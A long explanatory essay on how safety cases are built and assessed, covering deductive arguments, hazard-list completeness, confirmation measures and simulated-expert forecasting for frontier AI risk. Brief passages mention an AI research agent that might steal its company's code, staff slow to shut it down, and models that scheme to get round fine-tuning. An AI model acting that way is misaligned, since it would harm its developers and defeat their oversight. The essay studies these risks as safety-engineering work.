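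A plug-in then turns the safety case into a program for answer set programming, a method of automated reasoning from facts and rules. Evidence becomes facts, reasoning steps become rules and the top claim becomes a query. A solver called s(CASP) works backwards from the query to find rules and facts that establish it. If it finds them, it prints the chain of reasoning. Otherwise, the user can query the opposite of the top claim to get an explanation of what went wrong, including any unresolved objections.

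The more novel checks need further rules, written by people who know the subject. The researchers tried several kinds on the drone:

- Consistency rules list properties that conflict. An object cannot both have no vulnerabilities and have residual security risks, even if those two statements are fifty pages apart.
- Adequacy rules list what a claim needs beneath it. To claim that the software passed its requirements tests under DO-178C, the aviation guideline, developers must show that the tests covered the requirements, that the software passed them and that they exercised enough of the code.
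- Completeness rules require the same property of every object of a type. One rule required every assessment of the drone to be finished, and the solver reported that the security assessment had no such claim.
- Compatibility rules forbid combining theories that do not belong together, such as one for the most critical aircraft software and one for a less critical level.

These checks find mistakes that are not visible in the shape of the graph, and they are easy to repeat whenever someone edits a large safety case. But the solver detects a conflict only if somebody has written a rule for it. It also accepts the diagram's reasoning steps as given, so it would derive "the risk is acceptably low" from "a technician tested the interlock in March" unless an adequacy rule required more. And if a developer enters "uplift" as the same property in two claims that use the word differently, the symbolic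 version contains the same equivocation. The researchers say that people who write and evaluate safety cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors responded positively, but do not count the errors that the tool found or missed.

Symbols also make a safety case harder to read for many of the people who need it. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), who work on machine-checked safety cases, acknowledge that the cases are mainly for human readers. Murugesan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by keeping the English sentence and adding a short form beside it, but the solver then cannot check most of the sentence's meaning.

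### Should every step be deductive?

An argument can be deductive without symbols, as in "All men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal." Natural language deductivism requires arguments of this kind. They resemble mathematical proofs, except that their premises are reasonable or plausible rather than certain, so their conclusions are only reasonable or plausible too.

Rushby wants deductive steps mainly because an inductive step conceals a gap of unknown size. He also considers deductive steps easier to review. Nobody can hold a whole safety case in mind, so reviewers need to judge it one step at a time. For a deductive step, the reviewer only has to decide whether the subclaims guarantee the claim, while for an inductive step the reviewer has to decide how much of a gap to tolerate. Rushby argues that if the gap is insignificant, the writers could have called the step deductive,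 and if something elsewhere in the case addresses the gap, the reviewer can no longer judge the step on its own.

He also thinks inductive steps encourage padding. Writers who cannot guarantee a conclusion tend to keep adding material to increase the reader's confidence, and nobody can say when there is enough. He cites a complaint by Hawkins and others about "voluminous, rambling, ad infinitum arguments". A superfluous subclaim in a deductive step only lengthens the justification, so writers have a reason to leave it out.

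One objection is that deductive steps are very hard to write. Rushby answers that showing that a system is safe may be that hard, and an easier argument would then only hide the difficulty. He adds that developers can usually choose their intermediate claims, as mathematicians choose lemmas, and that a good choice can make the argument manageable.

A deeper objection comes from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who argued that nobody can list every exception to a physical law. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but not if it is encased in something rigid or someone is hammering one end flat. If Hempel was right, even a law of physics with a long list of conditions supports its predictions only inductively, and an engineer's rule about brakes can hardly do better. Rushby grants that unknown exceptions may exist, but questions the value of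 calling the step inductive, since nobody can estimate how much they do not know. He thinks the label also affects how people behave. Writers of an inductive step admit that there may be other conditions and move on, while writers of a deductive step list their conditions and declare that "this is where we make our stand", which invites reviewers to challenge them.

Graydon doubts that making a step deductive removes any uncertainty. A typical safety argument starts from the premises that the developers searched adequately for hazards and that they control every hazard they found, and concludes that they control all hazards. This step is inductive, because an accident caused by a missed hazard would refute the conclusion without refuting either premise. Changing the first premise to "the developers identified all hazards" makes the step deductive, but in Graydon's view this only moves the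 unavoidable induction elsewhere. A one-in-twenty chance that the search missed a hazard becomes a one-in-twenty chance that the new premise is false.

Rushby accepts this because he aims only to confine the doubt to premises that people can check against evidence. Graydon is right that the total uncertainty stays the same, and the deductive version also has a drawback that he does not mention. Its new premise requires the developers to assert that they found everything, when they know only that they searched well. That is acceptable only if readers understand that the premise still needs support. If they take it for a finding, the deductive argument is more misleading than the inductive one.

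Some safety engineers have preferred to express doubt inside the steps. Their notations draw heavily on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who thought that classical logic neglected how people reason about practical matters. In one of his examples, scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Petersen is a Swede, so almost certainly Petersen is not a Roman Catholic. Toulmin called "almost certainly" a qualifier. Rushby considers Toulmin's approach better suited to ethics or aesthetics, where people may not agree even on the premises. But he would like writers who use inductive steps to label them with qualifiers, and notes that safety cases seem not to include any.

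Barrett and colleagues adopt a looser form of natural language deductivism. They expect a safety case to mix deductive and inductive arguments, and call it sound if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step passes a chosen threshold of probability or credibility. Most of their inductive steps connect evidence to a claim. For example, a successful test of the emergency protocol supports the claim that the company will shut the system down within a day. Bloomfield and Rushby also treat those steps as matters of judgement, so the two approaches hardly differ in the seven-day example.

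They would differ if a writer placed inductive steps higher up, between one claim and another, because passing a threshold at each step does not ensure that the conclusion passes it. With five such steps in a row, each 90 per cent reliable and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold is about 59 per cent. However, the looser reading better describes what people write. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that steps in current safety cases are often inductive, and their rule in 2020 was "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In their later account, developers who cannot make a step deductive must explicitly acknowledge the doubt and manage it.

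Graydon also complains that there is too little evidence that formal arguments help. He searched four digital libraries for proposals to make safety or security arguments formal and selected 20 papers. The proposals included fixing the rules of the diagrams, replacing words with symbols and using deductive logic. Six papers claimed or implied that checking an argument by machine justifies more confidence in its conclusion, but none of the six supported this with substantial evidence. Graydon chose the papers alone and read only the first sixty results of the largest searches, so he may have missed some. Rushby, whose proposals were among the 20, had called for experiments to find out whether formal arguments help.

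Graydon and Rushby also draw different lessons from the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found in published safety cases. Graydon observes that formal verification alone could not have detected such fallacies. Rushby agrees that they were not exactly errors of logic, but believes that writing the arguments deductively would have made them less likely and easier to find. These views are compatible, as the faulty argument about crew training in the vertical separation case shows. Written as a deductive step, it becomes "if the developers specified these parts of the training, its design is valid". A program would accept that sentence as a premise, but a human reader would probably object to it. The reader would be less likely to object if the same step were drawn as an arrow.

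Reviewing one step at a time can also miss problems. Graydon gives the example of measurements of how long a program takes to run, which engineers may have made on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts the program. Whether the false assumption matters depends on what the argument uses the measurements for, so a reviewer who sees only the claim and its evidence cannot tell. Rushby likewise requires the people who establish a subclaim and the people who rely on it to give it the same meaning. If a team divides a large safety case among several reviewers, somebody therefore has to read each subclaim twice, once with the evidence below it and once with the claim above it.

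## How can anyone show that nothing has been left out?

Reading each subclaim twice helps reviewers find gaps between claims already in the safety case, but not hazards that nobody wrote down. People have to search for missing premises, hazards and doubts in different ways.

### Missing premises, hazards and doubts

To find a missing premise, a reviewer takes one step of the argument and tries to imagine a case in which all its subclaims are true but its parent claim is false. In the seven-day shutdown argument, a weekend between two stages was enough to create such a case. The reviewer needs only the written argument for this check, and the writers can close the gap with a side-claim. Barrett and colleagues include this in a checklist for AI developers, advising them to add "completeness claims" wherever a step assumes that they have identified all the relevant cases.

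Someone has to know the system and its surroundings to tell whether such a claim is true. Barrett and colleagues give an example that limits the damage from a new kind of cyberattack to $1 billion, and they point out that it considers only monetary harm. An attack that closed a hospital's emergency department could kill people and cost far less than $1 billion.

Missing doubts are the hardest omissions to rule out. A hazard analyst can at least work through a design or a list of tasks, but a doubt may concern a hazard, a test, the meaning of a word or the search for doubts itself. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a step for working out how far a set of doubts should lower confidence in a claim. This step needs a side-claim justifying that the set contains "all and only the relevant sources of doubt". The argument for that side-claim may be open to further doubts that nobody has listed, so the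 developers need some rule for when to stop looking.

### Supporting the claim that a list is complete

Sometimes a definition makes a list complete. The cyber template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones, and if "novel" means anything that is not conventional, every attack is one or the other. This completeness is easy to get because everything unfamiliar goes into one category, but the developers still have to say something about what that category contains.

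For most hazard lists, developers instead offer evidence about how they made the list. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, including one for hazard analysis. That template includes claims that the analysts had adequate criteria for judging risk, used an appropriate process, and were suitably qualified and experienced. It also includes claims about the results, such as that the analysis identified all relevant scenarios.

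An appropriate process usually means a systematic one. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes one that Leveson helped to develop, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and organisations, and examine every command in it. For the command that applies a lift's emergency brake, they would ask four questions:

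- What if the controller does not give the command?
- What if it gives the command when braking is dangerous?
- What if it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- What if the command lasts too long or stops too soon?

The last question might lead the analysts to identify a brake that releases while a rescue crew is still working in the shaft. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

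The questions make it harder to skip a command, but the answers still come from the analysts. Qualified people can follow a good process carefully and still miss a hazard, so evidence that the work was done well does not guarantee that every hazard was found. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how often such teams miss hazards.

### What happens when two teams analyse the same system

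The best test would compare a team's list with everything that went wrong during the system's life, but that life can last decades. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers often compare methods with one another instead. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used three methods to identify safety requirements for software. One of the methods, STPA, was the most effective and took the longest. Such a comparison can rank methods, but the best of the three may still have missed a lot.

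In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues looked at how far two lists overlapped. They studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, met separately on the same day. Both teams had the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks.

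One team spent two hours on a structured what-if technique, answering questions such as what would happen if nobody obtained the patient list. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of failure modes and effects analysis. At each task its members asked what could fail and why, and then scored each failure for likelihood and severity. The researchers compared the two lists:

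| | What-if team | Failure-modes team |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other team's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly covered by the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ slightly because one broad risk could match two narrower ones. More than half of each list was missing from the other. The failure-modes team gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. Seven of these had no match on the other list, and the other five had only partial matches.

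The shorter meeting may explain part of the difference, and none of the participants had used these methods before. Experienced analysts with several months to work might agree more. But people use a structured method partly to make the result depend less on who does the analysis, and here the result still depended heavily on who did it.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two searches can also provide an estimate of what neither found. Biologists developed the technique, called capture-recapture, to count fish and waterfowl. Suppose team A finds *A* hazards, team B finds *B*, and both find *C* of the same ones. Team B has then found a fraction *C*/*A* of team A's hazards. If it found the same fraction of all the hazards, then

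total number of hazards ≈ *A* × *B* / *C*

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and used the statistician Chapman's refined version of this formula. They estimated a total of 190 risks. The teams had found about 110 different risks between them, so the estimate implies that neither team found the other 80 or so.

The figure is very uncertain. Counting partial matches as full matches would give a total of about 150, and ignoring them would give about 260. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, found that Chapman's formula tends to underestimate the total, especially when the overlap is small. For the clinic, their correction would raise the total only to about 200.

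A larger problem is the assumption that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 50 are obvious and 50 obscure. Each team finds 80 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. On average, each will find 45 hazards, and about 32 will be on both lists because both teams find most of the obvious ones. The formula then gives a total of roughly 62. The teams have found about 58 between them, so they would conclude that only a few remain, when 42 do.

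Some hazards may have had no chance of appearing on either list. Earlier investigations of the warfarin service had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but it barely came up in either workshop. The diagram covered only tasks under the service's direct control, so the teams had little reason to discuss anything else. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. Adding more teams that used the same diagram would have made the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still have left out these hazards.

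Researchers have nevertheless applied the technique widely. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), a paper on AI agents, cites uses in software inspections and in security audits by language models. Such an estimate is most useful as a warning, because a small overlap is good evidence that at least one team missed a lot. Two teams may overlap heavily only because they think alike.

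Records of real incidents can reveal failures that analysts did not imagine. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares two hospital teams' separate analyses of the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were common to both. The researchers also examined 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure.

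The researchers also sent the results to 56 healthcare professionals who had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors, and one pointed out that the teams had left out allergy checks. A hospital could have found both omissions with little effort by reading its own incident reports and asking one more doctor.

### When to stop looking

Under the standard of indefeasibility, a team can stop searching once it is confident that no credible remaining doubt would change the decision. This is less demanding than finding every hazard. If the 80 or so risks that both clinic teams missed were all trivial, the teams would already have searched enough.

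However, a team can't tell from its own list whether the missing hazards are trivial. After the warfarin workshops, Potts and colleagues asked the ten participants whether their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care. Nine said yes, but the earlier investigations strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, which the workshops had hardly discussed.

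This is an imperfect test of the stopping rule. Nine of the ten participants also complained of a lack of time, so they were not claiming to have finished the search, and nobody had asked them to look for objections to their own list. But if they had been writing a safety case, they could sincerely have claimed that no serious hazard remained. The rule depends on the developers' confidence, and in this clinic the participants' confidence was a poor guide to what they had missed.

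Patient understanding was another known problem at the clinic. The failure-modes team raised it, set it aside because it did not fit the method's structure, and left it out of the results. The stopping rule would have worked better if someone had kept a list of such topics and returned to them before ending the search. Potts and colleagues similarly recommend that teams record issues that seem out of scope and regularly review whether the scope needs to change.

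A team can also use an outside check to decide when to stop searching. Webster and Kemp note that researchers who review medical literature have used overlap to decide when a search is complete. A safety team could have a second team start from a different diagram and reopen the search if the lists disagreed badly. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask developers to compare their safety case with other sources of information and explain any surprising disagreement. At the clinic, a comparison with the earlier investigations would have revealed the missing hazards before anyone declared the search finished.

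### Do frontier AI safety cases rest on a hazard analysis?

Feakins and colleagues argue that all safety assurance depends on identifying hazards. Engineers first establish what the system is and where people will use it. Then they look for events that could cause harm, reduce the risk of each one and record what they did. Safety cases for frontier AI have mostly begun with a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or deceiving the developers. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazardous events these cases should cover.

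Feakins and colleagues also find that writers define harm inconsistently. One influential proposal, by Clymer and others, concerns only catastrophes on the scale of "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system pursuing a badly specified goal, a problem safety engineers already know about, counts as a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides.

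A list of hazards can be complete only for a given definition of harm, and a narrower definition makes the list easier to finish. A developer who considers only catastrophes could truthfully call a short list complete even if it leaves out, for example, a chatbot that worsens some users' mental illness. The safety case's top claim would then also have to be limited to catastrophes, and readers might not notice the restriction.

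Mylius makes a related criticism of the safety frameworks that AI companies published in 2024 and 2025. The frameworks describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius concludes that the companies therefore cannot be highly certain that they have not missed a significant risk. The hospital studies suggest that a single team could not be certain of this even with a systematic method.

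To show what such a method could add, Mylius applied STPA to an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might steal its code. One unsafe action it identified was that the staff in charge of the safeguards might be slow to shut the agent down after an attempted theft. Testing the model alone would not reveal this delay, because it comes from the staff. But Mylius took a list of 18 hazards as given and examined only one in detail. The demonstration therefore concerns the search for causes of a known hazard, and gives little evidence about whether the list was complete.

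Buhl and others, whose work Feakins and colleagues criticise, had already offered a reason why hazard analysis is difficult for frontier AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), they wrote that the opaque workings and open-ended uses of these systems make it particularly hard to predict whether and how they will cause harm. Analysts can work through everything a lift does because it only carries people between floors, but no diagram of tasks covers all the uses of a language model, since the same model may write software, advise patients and negotiate contracts.

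This explains why a list might be incomplete, but developers still have to make one. Feakins and colleagues accept that advanced AI brings new kinds of hazardous events and that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer. Their example also shows how hard the task is. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they examine two hazardous events, which they describe as two of many. A finished safety case would also have to cover the others and defend a side-claim that none was missing.

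### Hazards that nobody has foreseen

Barrett and colleagues suggest that AI safety cases need a separate category for doubts about the outside world, which they call contextual doubt. It covers factors beyond the developer's control that strongly affect safety, such as attackers who acquire new tools after the system's release. Bloomfield and Rushby's existing categories mostly concern the safety case itself. Barrett and colleagues call their proposal preliminary, and it partly overlaps with a category for reasoning that is valid but unsound in the context of use. The new name may still be useful because it prompts reviewers to consider what could change outside the company.

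One response to contextual doubt is to keep watching after deployment, as in the seven-day shutdown argument. But when Barrett and colleagues examine the monitoring, they run into a circle:

1. The developers cannot assess unknown attacks in advance, so they promise to detect them after release.
2. The monitoring may fail, since attackers try to avoid detection and some have exploited security flaws unnoticed for long periods.
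3. If the developers cannot remove this doubt, they may accept it as a residual doubt only after assessing the risk.
4. To assess the risk, they need to know how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do. They introduced monitoring because they did not know this.

Barrett and colleagues think that the same problem may arise for other kinds of harm and other kinds of safety argument. Monitoring is still useful despite the circle, because a company that watches for new attacks will catch some of them and can add each one to the next version of its hazard list. But the company cannot use monitoring to prove that the original list was long enough.

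A problem may also be detected too late to undo. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code for its products. They list the code in products already shipped as one challenge to the claim that the company could withdraw the agent in time. Switching off the agent would leave that code running in customers' robots.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that one possible way out of the circle is to rely more on resilience and argue that it will be sufficient, but they do not develop the idea. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers has some protection against any attack that disables them, including one that nobody has imagined. Its managers need to consider only the effects of an attack, which are probably fewer than the methods. But they would still have to list those effects, and a plan for working on paper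 would not cover an attack that quietly altered patients' records while leaving the computers running.

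## How is it decided that the evidence is good enough?

Once developers have listed a hazard, they need evidence that they have it under control. They may give a reviewer many test reports and still disagree with her about what the reports establish, so Bloomfield and Rushby use separate blocks for what somebody measured and for what the measurement shows about the system.

### From a measurement to a conclusion

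Bloomfield and Rushby give a software example in which engineers report that their tests achieved MC/DC coverage. This means, roughly, that the tests showed each condition in the program's decisions affecting the outcome. The engineers' claim is about something measured, and a reviewer can check it against the test records, which should describe the methods and tools used. The developers then use it to support a useful claim, that the program contains no unreachable code. That step needs its own justification because it relies on a theory of why such tests would expose unreachable code.

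Developers who merge the two claims can draw the wrong conclusion, as Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate with the statistician Abraham Wald's work on bombers in the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour. In their account, inspections of damaged planes had produced these figures:

| Part of the plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engines | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
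| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of the plane | 1.80 |

The decision about where to put armour depends on survival, but the inspectors measured only damage, and only on planes that had come back. On those planes, the fuselage had the most holes of the three named parts, which suggests that a plane can take many hits there and still fly home. Many of the planes hit in the engines never reached the inspectors, so the armour should go on the engines.

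Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of his wartime memoranda, shows how to calculate the difference. He invents a mission of 400 planes, of which 359 return with 202 hits between them, and assumes that hits fall on each part in proportion to its area. The engines make up 26.9 per cent of the area but have only 19.3 per cent of the holes. A plane survives a hit 85 per cent of the time on average, so its chance of surviving a hit on the engines is

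0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269 = 0.61

A hit on the engines therefore brings the plane down 39 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a hit on the fuselage. In a safety case, the assumption about area would be a side-claim. If enemy gunners had rarely hit the engines, the small number of holes there would not be a sign of weakness.

The popular version of the story is partly legend. Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that the memoranda contain no advice about armour. However, W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the research group, confirmed that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most holes and that Wald had allowed for the missing planes. The four figures in the table also seem to come from Wald's invented example rather than from real bombers, since dividing the hits in that example by the areas he gives produces exactly the same numbers.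 The reasoning is still correct, but the mix-up over the figures' origin shows why Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to record where each piece of evidence came from.

### How much did the evidence add?

A reviewer might judge a useful claim by its probability given the evidence, written P(C|E) for a claim C and evidence E. This probability can be high for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Suppose a lift inspector is already 90 per cent confident in a brake because thousands of lifts use the same design. The manufacturer then sends her a certificate that it sends out with every brake, good or bad. The certificate gives her no reason to change her confidence, so P(C|E) is still 0.9.

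Confirmation measures are formulas for how much a piece of evidence changes the support for a claim. One comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]

The certificate scores log(0.9/0.9), which is zero. If the inspector had started neutral, at 0.5, and a test had raised her confidence to 0.9, the test would score log(0.9/0.5), or 0.26 in base 10. Evidence that makes a claim less probable has a negative score.

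Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 can score at most log(1/0.5), or 0.30, even after seeing a conclusive proof. Bloomfield and Rushby call 0.26 "rather lukewarm" and suggest trying another measure, but the score is low as much because of the starting point as because of the test.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, used a measure that compares the claim with its opposite:

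Good(C, E) = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The table below uses invented figures for two tests of a lift brake. The last column is for an inspector who starts out neutral and sees the brake pass.

| Test | Chance that a good brake passes | Chance that a bad brake passes | Good's measure | Confidence after a pass |
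|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full car | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Half-full car | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 52% |

An inspector who asks only whether a good brake would pass gets the same answer for both tests. To use Good's measure, she must also suppose that the brake is bad and work out how it could still pass. Someone who wants the system approved is unlikely to do this unprompted. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, developers defend their method of checking whether test results are correct by showing that it worked well on the previous version of the system. Without knowing more, an assessor would expect that record whether or not the method suits the new version, so the record is no evidence that it does.

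Evidence can fit a claim and still count against it. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) repeat an example of Good's about the claim that all ravens are black. One possible world has 100 ravens, all black, and another has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Each world also has a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so it counts against the claim, with a score of about −1. Similarly, a report that testers found and fixed 200 faults fits the claim that a program is now free of faults, but such a report may be more likely if the program was badly written.

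Good's measure also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after the evidence to the odds before it. The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the odds from 1 to 9 and scores 0.95. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 scores 2.00, but only 0.30 on Keynes's measure.

The two measures can rank evidence in opposite orders. Evidence that raises a claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 scores 0.48 on Keynes's measure, more than evidence that raises it from 0.5 to 0.99. On Good's measure the scores are 0.59 and 2.00, so the second ranks higher, as most engineers would expect. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that rankings can differ, but think the measures are likely to agree about strong evidence. This example shows that they may not, so a safety case should give the probabilities before and after the evidence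 as well as the score.

### Why a different kind of evidence adds more than repetition

Suppose the inspector has seen the brake stop a full car and is 90 per cent confident in it. Call that pass E₁. She can now repeat the test or do something else, and Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for how much the new evidence, E₂, would add:

P(C|E₂ and E₁) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

The left side is the factor by which E₂ raises the probability of the claim. It is largest when E₂ would surprise someone who knew only E₁, but not someone who also knew that the claim was true.

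If the inspector repeats the test with the same weights, a good brake will pass 99 per cent of the time. A bad brake that passed once may have done so for a reason that still applies, such as weights lighter than their labels, so suppose it passes again 90 per cent of the time. She is already 90 per cent confident that the brake is good, so the overall chance of a second pass is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 0.981. A second pass multiplies her confidence by 0.99/0.981, which raises it to just under 91 per cent.

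Suppose she instead measures the brake's springs and linings, an inspection that a bad brake would pass only 10 per cent of the time. The overall chance of a pass falls to 0.901, so a pass multiplies her confidence by 0.99/0.901, raising it to about 99 per cent. The measurements raise her confidence more because light weights could not have affected them.

The same rule applies to Good's measure. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) explains that an assessor can add the weights of two pieces of evidence, but must calculate the second weight assuming the first piece has already been observed. Calculated this way, the repeated test adds 0.04 and the inspection adds 1.00. An assessor who ignored this condition would add 0.95 for every repetition, and could become almost certain that a brake works by testing it ten times with the same faulty test weights.

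Barrett and colleagues apply the idea to the claim that monitoring detects every new type of cyberattack within a day. Two possible sources of information are automated analysis of dark-web chat groups and intelligence shared by companies' security teams. Barrett and colleagues treat these sources as more diverse the less the attacks they reveal overlap. But a small overlap would also be evidence against the claim, because by the capture-recapture reasoning used for hazard lists, two searches that rarely find the same attacks have probably both missed many. Combining the sources would improve the monitoring. To get diverse evidence that the monitoring works, the company could stage some attacks and see how many the monitoring detects.

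### Where do the probabilities come from?

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts could set a pointer on a coloured scale or choose from a list of phrases. "Very confident" stands for 0.99, "confident" for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5, "surprised" for 0.1 and "very surprised" for 0.01. They also allow assessors to use the ideas without numbers. An assessor who does give numbers can calculate Keynes's measure in a second way, as log [ P(E|C) / P(E) ], which should give the same result. If the two results differ, her judgements conflict. If they match, her judgements may still be wrong.

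One objection is that people are bad at judging probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a well-known example in which one person in 100 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease, but people's answers average 85 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby think people may instead be judging how strongly the result supports the diagnosis. That support is strong, since the result scores 1.0 on Good's measure.

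If this explanation is right, people may be good at weighing evidence but still give the wrong number when asked for P(C|E). An expert reviewing a test of a rare fault could make the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to state which quantity they mean and to use the rules of probability to convert one into the other.

Some probabilities are easy to assign. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a claim that an AI system scored no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice" on a set of tasks. The claim follows directly from the test result, so the probability of the claim given the evidence, P(C|E), is 1. But this claim covers only what was measured. Later judgements are harder, such as forecasting whether executives would really shut down a profitable system within a day.

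Many AI risk estimates depend on judgements of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, observes that evaluators design most tests to be repeatable and comparable across models, often in simplified conditions, whereas risk estimates concern attackers who adapt. Experts fill the gap with their own judgement, and Jackson and colleagues warn that relying on it too heavily moves the uncertainty into subjective opinion.

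### Asking fifty simulated experts

The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, is a way to collect such judgements. Each expert independently gives estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

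In 2025 Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well out of date. They set up 50 simulated experts and shared 40 roles among them, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. Each expert estimated the probability of an event. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points or more, the experts saw a summary and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards the experts whose answers had changed least between rounds.

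Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had known answers but were posted after the model's training data ended. Although the human forecasters had seen more recent news, the simulated panel was better calibrated on these questions, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyber safety case was justified. The lowest estimate was 19 per cent, for the possibility that models scheme and get round fine-tuning (further training). The other seven ranged from 62 per cent, for limited knowledge of how people might enhance the model, to 73 per cent, for the possibility that attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation. Over ten runs, the estimates for each doubt had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

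Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage, and it does make the procedure repeatable. But 50 copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little new evidence. Giving more weight to experts who do not change their minds favours stubborn experts as well as well-informed ones.

The forecasting test gives only limited support to the eight estimates. A forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "40 per cent" to every question would be perfectly calibrated. The panel also avoided extreme probabilities on the Metaculus questions, so the estimates may cluster around two-thirds partly because the model tends to avoid extremes. And the Metaculus questions had definite answers, whereas Barrett and colleagues summarise one of the doubts as "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed". Some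 certainly do, so it is unclear what claim the 69 per cent probability applies to.

Later researchers have used stronger models and more relevant tests. Lorenz and Fritz gave panels of five simulated experts the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks and asked them to estimate one hidden result at a time. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Averaging the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' estimates became much worse when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, so the panels were using the information they received.

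Their other results cast doubt on how much variety the 40 roles added. When one model played different roles, its estimates were 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round and only 0.5 apart after feedback. When different models played the same role, their estimates were 4.8 points apart in the first round and still 4.4 apart after feedback. The ranges that the simulated experts gave for the hidden results contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models. A procedure that stops when copies of one model agree uses neither of these signals.

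The wording of the questions also affected the estimates. In a repeat of a human study of ransomware, most of the simulated experts took an ambiguous question about the size of ransom payments to include victims who pay nothing. Their estimates were too low until the researchers reworded it. The researchers found the problem by reading the models' reasons, and being able to do so is a practical benefit of the method. Anyone repeating the experiment on the eight doubts would first need to turn each doubt into a question with a definite answer.

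Comparison with human experts cannot show whether the models' estimates are right. Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with two human panels that had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with an AI system's help. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by an average of 5 percentage points, but the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used nine human experts and five simulated ones, and had a cybersecurity specialist check the simulated estimates for implausible values. That check would probably miss a wrong estimate that looked plausible.

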